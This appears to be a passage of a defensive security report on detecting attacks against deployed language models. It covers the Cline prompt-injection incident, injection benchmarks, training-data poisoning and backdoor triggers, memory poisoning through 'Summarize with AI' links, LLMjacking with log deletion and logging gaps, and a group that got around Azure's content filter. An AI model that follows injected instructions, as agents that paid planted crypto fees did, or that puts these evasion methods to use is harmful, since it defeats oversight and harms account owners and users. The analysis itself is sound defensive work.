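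The best-documented real attack of 2026 involved Cline, an AI coding assistant. Developers install its command-line version from npm, a public store of software packages, and on 17 February somebody published an unauthorised version there. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account.

In December 2025, Cline's developers set up a bot to sort issues, the problem reports that people submit on the code-sharing site GitHub. The bot used Anthropic's Claude model and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the model would read its text. An attacker could use this to reach the credentials that Cline used to publish its software.

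The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he made the flaw public on 9 February, then removed the bot within about half an hour. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page it checked showed no active tokens. Eight days later, someone used the token that was still active to publish the altered version.

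The altered version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads. Rizwan says the altered version contained no malicious code and that nobody took user data. The same access would have let the publisher include something much worse.

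The unauthorised release is certain, but the role of injection is slightly less so. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Rizwan gives the same explanation, but says only that an attacker "could" use injection and doesn't identify the issue used. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, which uses public GitHub records, attributes a series of test issues on 31 January to the attacker. Injection is therefore the most likely route, and few real cases have better evidence.

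If those test issues did come from the attacker, Cline had 17 days to notice before the altered version appeared. The company could have recorded who opened each issue and which commands the bot ran next. An unusual command right after a stranger's issue would have justified an alert.

Attempted prompt injections are easier to find than successful ones. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google's researchers searched archived public web pages and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Some tried to steal data or delete files, but neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found a sophisticated campaign. Another security company, Zscaler, found live websites with hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small fee in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents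 into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that 4 of 26 models paid in Zscaler's isolated test. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested.

### How often injection succeeds

An injection success rate means little without the number of attempts the tester allowed. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

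The best model in that competition did much worse on another test, which used very strong attacks and allowed repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its failure rate as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The attempts are evidently not independent. If they were, the failure rate after n attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ, which is close to the measured figure after ten attempts (38%) but far above it after a hundred (over 99%). The model probably resists some kinds of attack almost every time and others hardly at all.

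Newer models are better at resisting prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes benchmark results from the security firm Gray Swan that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not given | 2.6% |
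| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not given | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 20.0% |

Gray Swan has since started publishing its own results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The choice of model clearly has a large effect on risk, and a company that hosts an open model itself may be taking on far more risk than it realises.

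Even a 0.2% success rate is not negligible when an attempt takes only an email. If that rate held for real mailboxes, one message to each of 10,000 employees would succeed about 20 times. The true rate could well be lower, because developers often test models without the extra safeguards they use in production. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of the injection tests on Claude Haiku 5.5 were run without them. The rate could also be higher, because an attacker can study one product for months.

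Near-perfect test results do not prove that prompt injection is solved. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that result still allows a failure rate of up to 2.3%, assuming the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score too well for the tests to be informative. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, failed a fifth of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark.

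Buyers also can't compare every developer's models on prompt injection. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 covered four settings and showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 in one setting, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### Is better design the answer?

Many security specialists would object that monitoring is the wrong response to a flaw like EchoLeak. The data leaves in about a second, and an alert a minute later can't bring it back. It would be better to build the assistant so that an attacker gains nothing from a successful injection.

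Willison (2025) argues that this kind of theft becomes possible when a system combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the leak, even if the model follows every malicious instruction. Copilot could refuse to load outside images in any answer that draws on an outside email. Chaikin and Sahib propose similar changes for browsers: a separate mode for agents and user confirmation before any sensitive action.

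A stricter version uses information-flow control. The system labels each piece of data with its origin, and anything the model produces from that data inherits the label. Ordinary software then applies fixed rules, such as not letting text labelled "untrusted" determine where a message goes, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed such a system, called FIDES, to block indirect prompt injection deterministically.

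This objection seems right about preventing theft. Reddy and Gujral reach a similar conclusion when they compare defences against EchoLeak. They expect that strict limits on which addresses the application can contact would stop the leak, but that monitoring outgoing data alone would not. Their comparison is theoretical, as they did not reproduce the attack. A company that can afford to fix the design or to monitor, but not both, should fix the design.

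But these designs make the assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral suggest that it should answer from internal sources by default and use outside ones only when the user asks. An employee who wants to know what a supplier has offered needs the supplier's email, and may also want it compared with an internal budget. Each such exception brings back some of the risk. Asking the user to confirm actions also protects less than it seems to. The Hacker News notes that one browser agent asked for approval to click something without explaining what or why.

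Designs also fail in practice. Microsoft already had three safeguards when Aim Security's researchers attacked Copilot, Perplexity's first fix didn't hold, and Cline believed it had cancelled a token that still worked. A trace can reveal such a failure if it records when untrusted text has influenced an action the design was supposed to prevent. This kind of trace needs the same labels showing where text came from as information-flow control, so a company that builds either one has already built much of what the other needs.

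Traces also help show whether anyone used the flaw before it was fixed, which no later design change can do. A company that learns of a flaw like EchoLeak in June needs to know what its assistant retrieved and where its links led in February. If it kept those records, it can search them for signs of the attacker's methods and warn the people affected.

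## Poisoned data and hidden triggers that ordinary tests do not activate

Data poisoning can begin much earlier than the EchoLeak attack, in which the attacker's text had to reach the model along with the employee's question. An attacker places material in a system's training data, retrieved documents or stored memory to change how the system behaves later. The aim is often a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes how researchers poisoned an image recognition model's training photographs so that it mistook a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. Testing the model on a thousand ordinary photographs would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

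### The 250-document experiment

Language models learn from huge amounts of public web text, and anyone can publish a web page. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which is an impractical amount for a large model. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption.

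Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

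Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears in its input, then produces nonsense. Anthropic suggests that someone could put such a trigger on a website to make a model unusable whenever it retrieves the page.

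The team measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If a model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the two sets. They counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

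For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1%, a share used in earlier work, would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It also may not hold for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier researchers found harder to implant. The team didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

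Anthropic also argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting their chosen pages into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed. This may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. A developer could presumably filter out pages of gibberish, but a backdoor built from normal-looking text would be harder to remove.

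### Why a test set misses the trigger

Half of the team's evaluation used text without the trigger, as an ordinary test would. The poisoned models wrote coherently on that half, so a tester who ran only that part would have approved them. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. It performed about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

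Testers cannot feasibly guess a trigger that is an arbitrary string. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, and trying them all at a million guesses per second would take about a billion years. The 3/n bound still holds for ordinary requests, but it doesn't limit how often the trigger appears, because the attacker decides when to send it.

The trigger can also be something that no user types. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the triggers include a user location of Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, and a formal writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread the trigger over several messages and others in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor. According to Smith and Ingram, compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can also activate a backdoor. A team that tests the full model in development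 but deploys the compressed one could therefore miss it.

Development environments make this worse because they tend to keep such conditions constant. At the online shop, every test account might use the office address and network. An attacker could choose a trigger that is common among real customers but never occurs in the office.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoor scanner developed at Microsoft that needs only the model's files and no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned training examples unusually well.

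The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and tries each one in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer. It also changes the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the input affects the next token, so that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

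The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from it activated the backdoor about half the time. But Souly and colleagues found that triggers that only resembled the real one mostly failed to activate their backdoors. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because one used fragments of the real trigger and the other used imitations, but a tester shouldn't count on setting off a backdoor by accident.

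*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88%, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. AI News puts the total number of poisoned models at 47, so the 88% does not cover all of them. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 21%. Anyone scanning thousands of models in a public repository would need a much tighter bound.

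Microsoft (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Backdoors with varied output, such as different pieces of insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. The scanner also can't examine a model that customers can only reach through a provider's service, so the shop couldn't use it on its rented model. According to AI News, the main option when the scanner flags a model is to discard it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training failed to remove such backdoors and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

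The scanner's assumption about memorised examples may also fail when a trigger is based on meaning. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built four backdoors of this kind. One makes a model quote Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. When they searched a backdoored model of their own for leaked training examples, only 1 of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

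The researchers instead compare the suspect model with a reference model. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and inspect the groups where the models' internal activity differs most.

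The researchers scored the top ten groups on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.74, compared with 0.01 for a random ordering. A backdoor that requires the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask for a policy position scored only 0.32, compared with 0.02 for a random ordering. These results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would contain some, but a real defender's collection might not.

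### Poisoning after release

A scan before release covers only the model's files at that moment. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that a clean model can acquire similar hidden behaviour later, through the documents, memory and tool descriptions the system gives it.

Suppose the shop's assistant can search product sheets written by suppliers. Someone with a supplier's password adds a sentence to one sheet saying that customers who mention the code BLUE40 can get a refund without returning the item. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, and because the sentence stays in the sheet, it can affect every conversation that retrieves it. The assistant still answers other questions correctly, so the shop could rerun all its original tests, none of which includes BLUE40, without finding a fault.

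An assistant's stored memory, the notes it carries from one conversation to the next, can preserve an attack after the original text is gone. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that deleting a malicious email does not remove the memory entries it has already created. Restoring an old backup might also bring the poisoned entries back.

Retraining on user data gives attackers another opportunity to poison a model, because customers then write some of the training examples. Having many honest customers may not dilute the effect of a few malicious ones. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share in fine-tuning too, and that increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The same pattern held when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. They also cite an attack that planted a backdoor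 through the human ratings used in training, so attackers may be able to poison a model even through a thumbs-up button.

### Recommendations planted in assistants' memory

*Compositional Threat Analysis* found no public report, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that went from a dormant instruction to large-scale destruction by agents. But attempts to poison memory are already common enough to be counted, and the best-documented ones come from marketers.

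Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. It found that 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance, had used 50 distinct prompts intended to plant promotional instructions in an assistant's memory. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

Many of the links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company weeks later when the user asks for advice. Microsoft traced the technique to freely available tools, including a software package that provides ready-made buttons.

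These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction, and it says the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, previously reported behaviour no longer worked. It is therefore unknown how many people have received biased advice because of these attempts.

Microsoft gives security teams queries that search for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". These would catch the known examples but could miss the same request if it used "keep in mind" or was written in another language. A match shows only that a link arrived or that somebody clicked it. The queries cover at most 30 days of raw data, but the biased advice may come later.

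A record of changes to the assistant's memory would be more useful. For each entry, the operator could store the time, the conversation, and whether the instruction was typed by the user or came from a link. If a link turned out to be malicious, the operator could then find and delete every entry it created. Users of Microsoft 365 Copilot can already view and delete their saved memories, but that helps only if they look and recognise an entry they never asked for.

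### What drift detection can notice

Many monitoring systems look for drift, such as a change in what customers ask about. Naveed and colleagues describe how operators compare production data with a baseline using statistical tests. One widely used measure is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts inputs into groups, called bins, and compares each bin's share in development, p, with its share in production, q:

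PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

Every bin contributes zero or more, because p − q and ln(p/q) always have the same sign. Suppose half of the shop's test questions were about parcels, but real customers ask more about products.

| Type of question | Development (p) | Production (q) | (p − q) ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Returns | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Products | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
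| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 indicate a major shift, so 0.24 would justify a closer look. Product questions are now the most common kind, although they made up the smallest part of the shop's tests.

A single triggered request barely changes the PSI. Suppose production matches development exactly over 100,000 requests, except that one customer sends a product question containing a trigger instead of asking about a parcel. The PSI rises from zero to about 0.0000000007. If a thousand customers did this, it would rise to only about 0.0007. The shop could give requests with the trigger their own bin, but only if it already knew the trigger.

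Poisoned memory or documents may not affect the population stability index (PSI) of a system's inputs at all, because customers keep asking the same questions. Applying the PSI to outputs could help if the poisoning is widespread, for example if the share of answers recommending one supplier suddenly doubles. It would not detect biased advice to one executive about one contract.

### Noticing a single triggered request

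An output check examines each answer or action directly, so it can work even if nobody knows the trigger. A sudden block of gibberish is easy to detect. The shop could also block any refund that has no recorded return, regardless of what the customer wrote or what the product sheet contained. A biased recommendation is much harder to catch because it may read like an unbiased one.

For such cases, the shop could send a sample of live requests to a reference model and compare the two models' decisions, such as whether to grant a refund. Their wording would differ too often to be a useful comparison. A reference model from another developer is less likely to have the same backdoor, though both models may have learned from the same poisoned web pages. If the operator suspects the memory or a document, it can rerun the request on the same model without that material. If a recommendation consistently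 disappears when one memory entry is removed, it probably came from that entry.

An operator that hosts its own model could also monitor the model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch language. Some internal features responded so reliably to the triggers that they made good detectors, although switching them off rarely stopped the behaviour. But the researchers already knew the triggers, and an operator looking for an unknown backdoor would first have to find the right features.

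Once someone discovers poisoned material, staff can use version records to find the conversations it may have affected. Suppose the shop finds the BLUE40 sentence on 12 June. If each trace includes the version of every retrieved document, staff can list all conversations that used the altered sheet and review the refunds. The sheet's history should show which account added the sentence and when. A company that retrains on user data needs similar records of which conversations went into each model version and which accounts they came from.

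Smith and Ingram recommend checksums or digital signatures for models obtained from elsewhere. These can reveal whether anyone has altered a file since its publisher released it, but not whether the publisher trained the model on poisoned data.

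## Stolen model access when usage logs are switched off: LLMjacking

In May 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig described an attack it called LLMjacking, in which intruders use stolen credentials to run language models at the account owner's expense. Unlike a poisoned model, the model itself works normally, so no pre-release evaluation could reveal the problem. If a thief used the online shop's cloud account, the shop's assistant would go on answering questions about parcels, and the first sign of trouble might be the monthly bill. (A customer who misuses access that he pays for is a different problem, because the account is his own.)

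### How the thieves got in and what they could cost

In *LLMjacking*, Brucato (2024) traces the attack to a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. The intruders broke in, copied the cloud credentials they found and used them to enter the owner's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. They were looking for access to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out models from Anthropic and other developers.

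Their script could test credentials for ten AI services. On Bedrock, it asked Claude for an answer with a maximum length of minus one token. Bedrock rejects such a request without generating any text, but an intruder can learn from the error whether the credentials give access to the model. A validation error means that they do, and "access denied" means that they don't.

The script also referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that relays requests between users and AI services. Its operator can load it with stolen credentials and let customers send prompts through it without seeing the credentials. Sysdig saw requests from software that matched this program. Brucato concludes that the intruders meant to sell access, though he doesn't describe a sale.

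He estimates that such an attack could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. Claude 2 cost an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, and he assumes a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, the geographic areas into which AWS divides its service:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080

This figure is the most an intruder could cost the owner by using every available token all day, not an actual bill. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) raised the potential cost to over $100,000 for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus. An intruder who reached the limit would also block the owner's requests, which even ordinary uptime monitoring should catch, so someone who wanted to keep his access would probably use less.

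Over several months, Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock by attackers. Of these, 61,000 came within three hours on 11 July 2024, or about 340 a minute. But Brucato mentions that "our setup" recorded as much data about the original attack as possible, which suggests that researchers had prepared at least some of the accounts. The spike therefore shows how fast attackers can use an account, but not how long an ordinary company would take to notice them.

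### Why the intruders checked the logging settings

Before using an account, the intruders checked whether Bedrock was saving prompts and responses. Brucato reports that OAI Reverse Proxy does not use any AWS credentials with this logging turned on, supposedly for "privacy". In May 2024, turning on logging could therefore deter some thieves.

By September this was less reliable, because Sysdig had seen intruders delete the logging configuration and carry on. Intruders had also begun to activate models that the account owner had never enabled, so leaving a model inactive offered little protection.

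Sysdig could read prompts only from intruders who didn't check for logging, or didn't care. About 95% of that material was role-play, and one user appeared to be a student at a Russian university working on a chatbot project. Intruders who took more care to avoid logging may have used the models quite differently.

### Two kinds of log

Bedrock's invocation log, which holds the prompts and responses, is still off by default, according to AWS's current documentation, *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Customers configure the log separately for each account and region, so a company that turns it on only in Frankfurt has no record of the prompts and responses from its calls in Virginia.

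The management log, which AWS calls CloudTrail, is a separate record of who did what in the account. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that this log starts when a customer opens an account and records ordinary model calls by default.

| | Management log | Invocation log |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | On for ordinary model calls | Off |
| Who called | Identity and internet address | Identity only |
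| What they called | Model, region and time | Model, region and time |
| Prompt and response | No | Yes |
| Token counts | Only for streamed answers | Yes |
| Changes to logging settings | Yes | No |

If a thief used the shop's credentials, the management log would record a call to Claude under the assistant's identity from an unfamiliar internet address. The shop couldn't tell from the log whether the thief wanted help with homework or with fraud. If the thief used a proxy, the address would be the proxy's, and hundreds of people could be using it.

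The invocation log can show what an intruder is using the model for. *When AI Gets Hijacked*, by the security company Permiso, describes capturing an intruder's full prompts and responses, which showed that he was running a sexual role-play chat service for his own users, with tricks to get around the model's content restrictions. A victim with only the management log would have seen many calls to a model.

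Each log misses some calls, even when both are on. The management log leaves out calls to Bedrock's ready-made agents unless the customer chooses to record them. The gap is larger at bedrock-mantle, a second network address through which programs can reach Bedrock's models. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, the management log omits model calls made there by default, and recording them costs extra. The invocation log does not currently capture them. With default settings, an intruder whose stolen credentials work at that address could therefore run a model without leaving an entry in either log.

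### The month when failed calls looked successful

With its first report, Sysdig published a detection rule for the monitoring tool Falco. The rule raises an alert when the management log shows a Bedrock "InvokeModel" call that ended in a validation error, which is the error the minus-one-token test produces.

A logging fault at AWS soon made that rule unreliable. Brucato (2024), in *Bedrock Slip*, reports that the last such error in Sysdig's records dates from 8 July 2024. After that, the management log recorded failed calls as successful, although the callers still received the error. Sysdig noticed on 16 July and told AWS the next day. AWS confirmed the fault on 22 July and said on 9 August that it had fixed it. The fault exposed no customer data.

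Brucato worries mainly about false alarms, because security tools often ignore failed calls and would have treated these as successful. But Sysdig's own rule looks for the error code, so for up to a month it would have missed intruders testing stolen credentials. A company that tried the rule in June and saw it work would have had no reason to doubt it in July. One remedy is to send a deliberately faulty request every day and check that the alert arrives.

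The rule has other gaps. AWS introduced another way to call models, "Converse", and Sysdig saw attackers adopt it within 30 days. Those calls don't appear in the log as "InvokeModel", so they need a separate rule. Calls through bedrock-mantle have a different source name, so a rule that filters on the old name will miss them even if the customer has paid to record them.

### A detection sequence for the shop

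Suppose the shop runs its assistant on Bedrock in Frankfurt under a single identity and has turned on both logs there. Someone steals a credential with broad permissions and uses it to delete the invocation log's configuration. The management log still records the deletion. Detection.FYI's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* reproduces a rule from the security company Elastic that alerts on such deletions.

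The rule lists likely false positives, which are legitimate changes administrators may make when they first set up the service, move logs to a new location or meet a compliance requirement. It recommends checking whether the identity, software and internet address are normally associated with such changes, and exempting planned work. It also recommends checking that the company still owns and monitors the logs' destination, since an intruder could leave logging on but redirect the logs to somewhere nobody looks. The rule raises no alert at a company that never turned the invocation log on, because there is nothing to delete.

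The intruder then calls a model in Virginia under an identity he has just created. The shop has only used one identity in one region, so either change should stand out. (He could have skipped the deletion if he had gone straight to Virginia, where the invocation log was never on.) Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* describes a more specific rule, which alerts when somebody with a long-term key lists the available models and calls one within 15 minutes. Elastic considers this unusual in production, where most legitimate systems use temporary credentials, but a developer trying out models from her laptop could also trigger the alert.

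Region alerts can also raise false alarms. If the customer has allowed it, AWS sometimes runs a request in a different region from the one that received it. The management log can show both regions for a streamed answer, and a rule that checks the wrong field would report an intruder whenever AWS moved a request.

Failed calls may jump next, or may have jumped earlier, since thieves often test a credential before doing anything else. But honest mistakes produce the same validation errors. If an engineer at the shop introduces a bug, the assistant might send thousands of faulty requests in an hour. So ten failures from an identity that appeared yesterday deserve more attention than a thousand from the assistant just after an update.

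The last sign is a jump in token use. Suppose the assistant handles 5,000 conversations a day at 2,000 tokens each, for a daily total of 10 million tokens. At the limit Brucato assumed, an intruder could use that many in 20 minutes in a single region, which would cost $160 at the 2024 price. If nobody noticed for 30 days, the bill could reach about $346,000. A thief who took only 100,000 tokens an hour would raise the shop's total by 24%, which the shop could mistake for a busy week.

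AWS's usage metrics give the shop a better basis for an alert on token use than the query AWS publishes for adding up tokens by identity. The metrics include token counts and are separate from the invocation log, while the query reads that log, which the intruder has just turned off. A sale or a longer set of instructions for the assistant could also trigger the alert. Counting calls instead of tokens causes other false alarms, because the management log contains two entries for each streamed answer, one for the request and one for its completion. AWS warns that counting both overstates the number of calls.

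Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. But if several appear within an hour and trace back to the same credential, the shop should cancel that credential before investigating what the intruder wanted.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented resale operation used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service rather than Bedrock. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft sued ten unidentified people on 19 December 2024. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of them, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into people who created the tools, people who supplied them (often at several levels of service and payment) and people who used them.

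According to Microsoft, the group used credentials that customers had accidentally exposed in public. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a program called de3u that sent users' image requests through a proxy to Azure along with a stolen key. The program also reported when Microsoft's filter had rejected a request, which helped the group learn how to get around the filter. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. These are a plaintiff's claims in a civil case, although Microsoft has direct access to its own service's records.

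Azure's logging differed from Bedrock's in that Microsoft itself stored prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, unless it had approved a customer's request to opt out. This probably mattered, because Microsoft could notice a theft even if the customer kept no logs. In late July 2024, it discovered that someone was generating prohibited content with customers' keys, and its investigation then found that the keys were stolen.

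Checking content can catch a thief only when the thief asks for something prohibited. Three of the people in the amended complaint gained unlawful access but did not appear to make any content that broke Microsoft's rules, so a content check would have had no reason to flag them. Only a change in who was calling, from where, or how much could have revealed them, and each customer knows its own normal pattern best.

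Microsoft's account of the discovery doesn't include when the misuse began, so the detection delay is unknown. Microsoft filed the lawsuit nearly five months after the discovery. A court order then let it seize a website the group depended on.

The financial loss is just as unclear. The complaint claims at least $5,000, the minimum the relevant law requires, and adds that the true cost is well above that. Larger figures come from an email sent to Microsoft's lawyers after the case became public. It mentions a proxy with over 3,500 users and the possible theft of "millions" from Azure. Microsoft published the email as an example of suspected members blaming one another, and it contains no measurements.

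### Faster attacks since late 2025

*AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) reports a later case from Sysdig, in which attackers used stolen credentials to gain full administrative control of an AWS account in under ten minutes. They compromised 19 identities and used Bedrock models and expensive processors. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* dates the incident to November 2025 and gives the time as eight minutes.

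That figure measures the attackers' speed, not how long the owner took to notice, but it suggests that reviewing the logs weekly is of little use. An intruder with administrative control can change most settings in the account, perhaps including the alerts, so the first warning should go to a person or system outside the account.

Some thieves don't need stolen credentials because the AI systems they target are unprotected. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes one such campaign, whose organisers resold access through a website called silver.inc. The security company Pillar recorded about 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or more than 500 a day. One system could account for many of these sessions, so the number of victims may be lower.

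Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. They have a commercial reason to make the threat look large, and they see mainly the systems they monitor. Outsiders can't easily check how many attacks Sysdig or Pillar saw. The companies' technical descriptions are easier to trust because anyone with an AWS account can check, for example, that the invocation log is off by default or that deleting its configuration leaves an entry in the management log.

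Another vendor's case, from Fortinet's research group FortiGuard Labs, shows why cancelling the stolen credential may not be enough. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* summarises how someone used a leaked administrator key to create a new identity, subscribed that identity to models through Amazon's marketplace and began calling them. If the owner had cancelled only the leaked key, the new identity could have kept working. The owner would need the management log to find every identity created with the key, then remove each one and confirm that it no longer worked, a check that Cline got wrong with its npm token.

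## Misuse visible only across many requests: an espionage campaign and model copying

A spy or a competitor can misuse a language model without stealing access to it, by opening a paid account and sending requests that look like ordinary work. Each request may be acceptable by itself, and the purpose is visible only across the whole series. Pre-release evaluations are poorly suited to finding this misuse because they usually score one answer or one conversation at a time. The model provider is in the best position to notice it, since all its customers' requests pass through its service. Anthropic has described two such cases from its live traffic.

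### An espionage campaign divided into small tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its model write and run programs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes had the backing of the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that it broke into a handful of them. (CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* refers to breaches of at least 30, but Anthropic's figure counts targets.)

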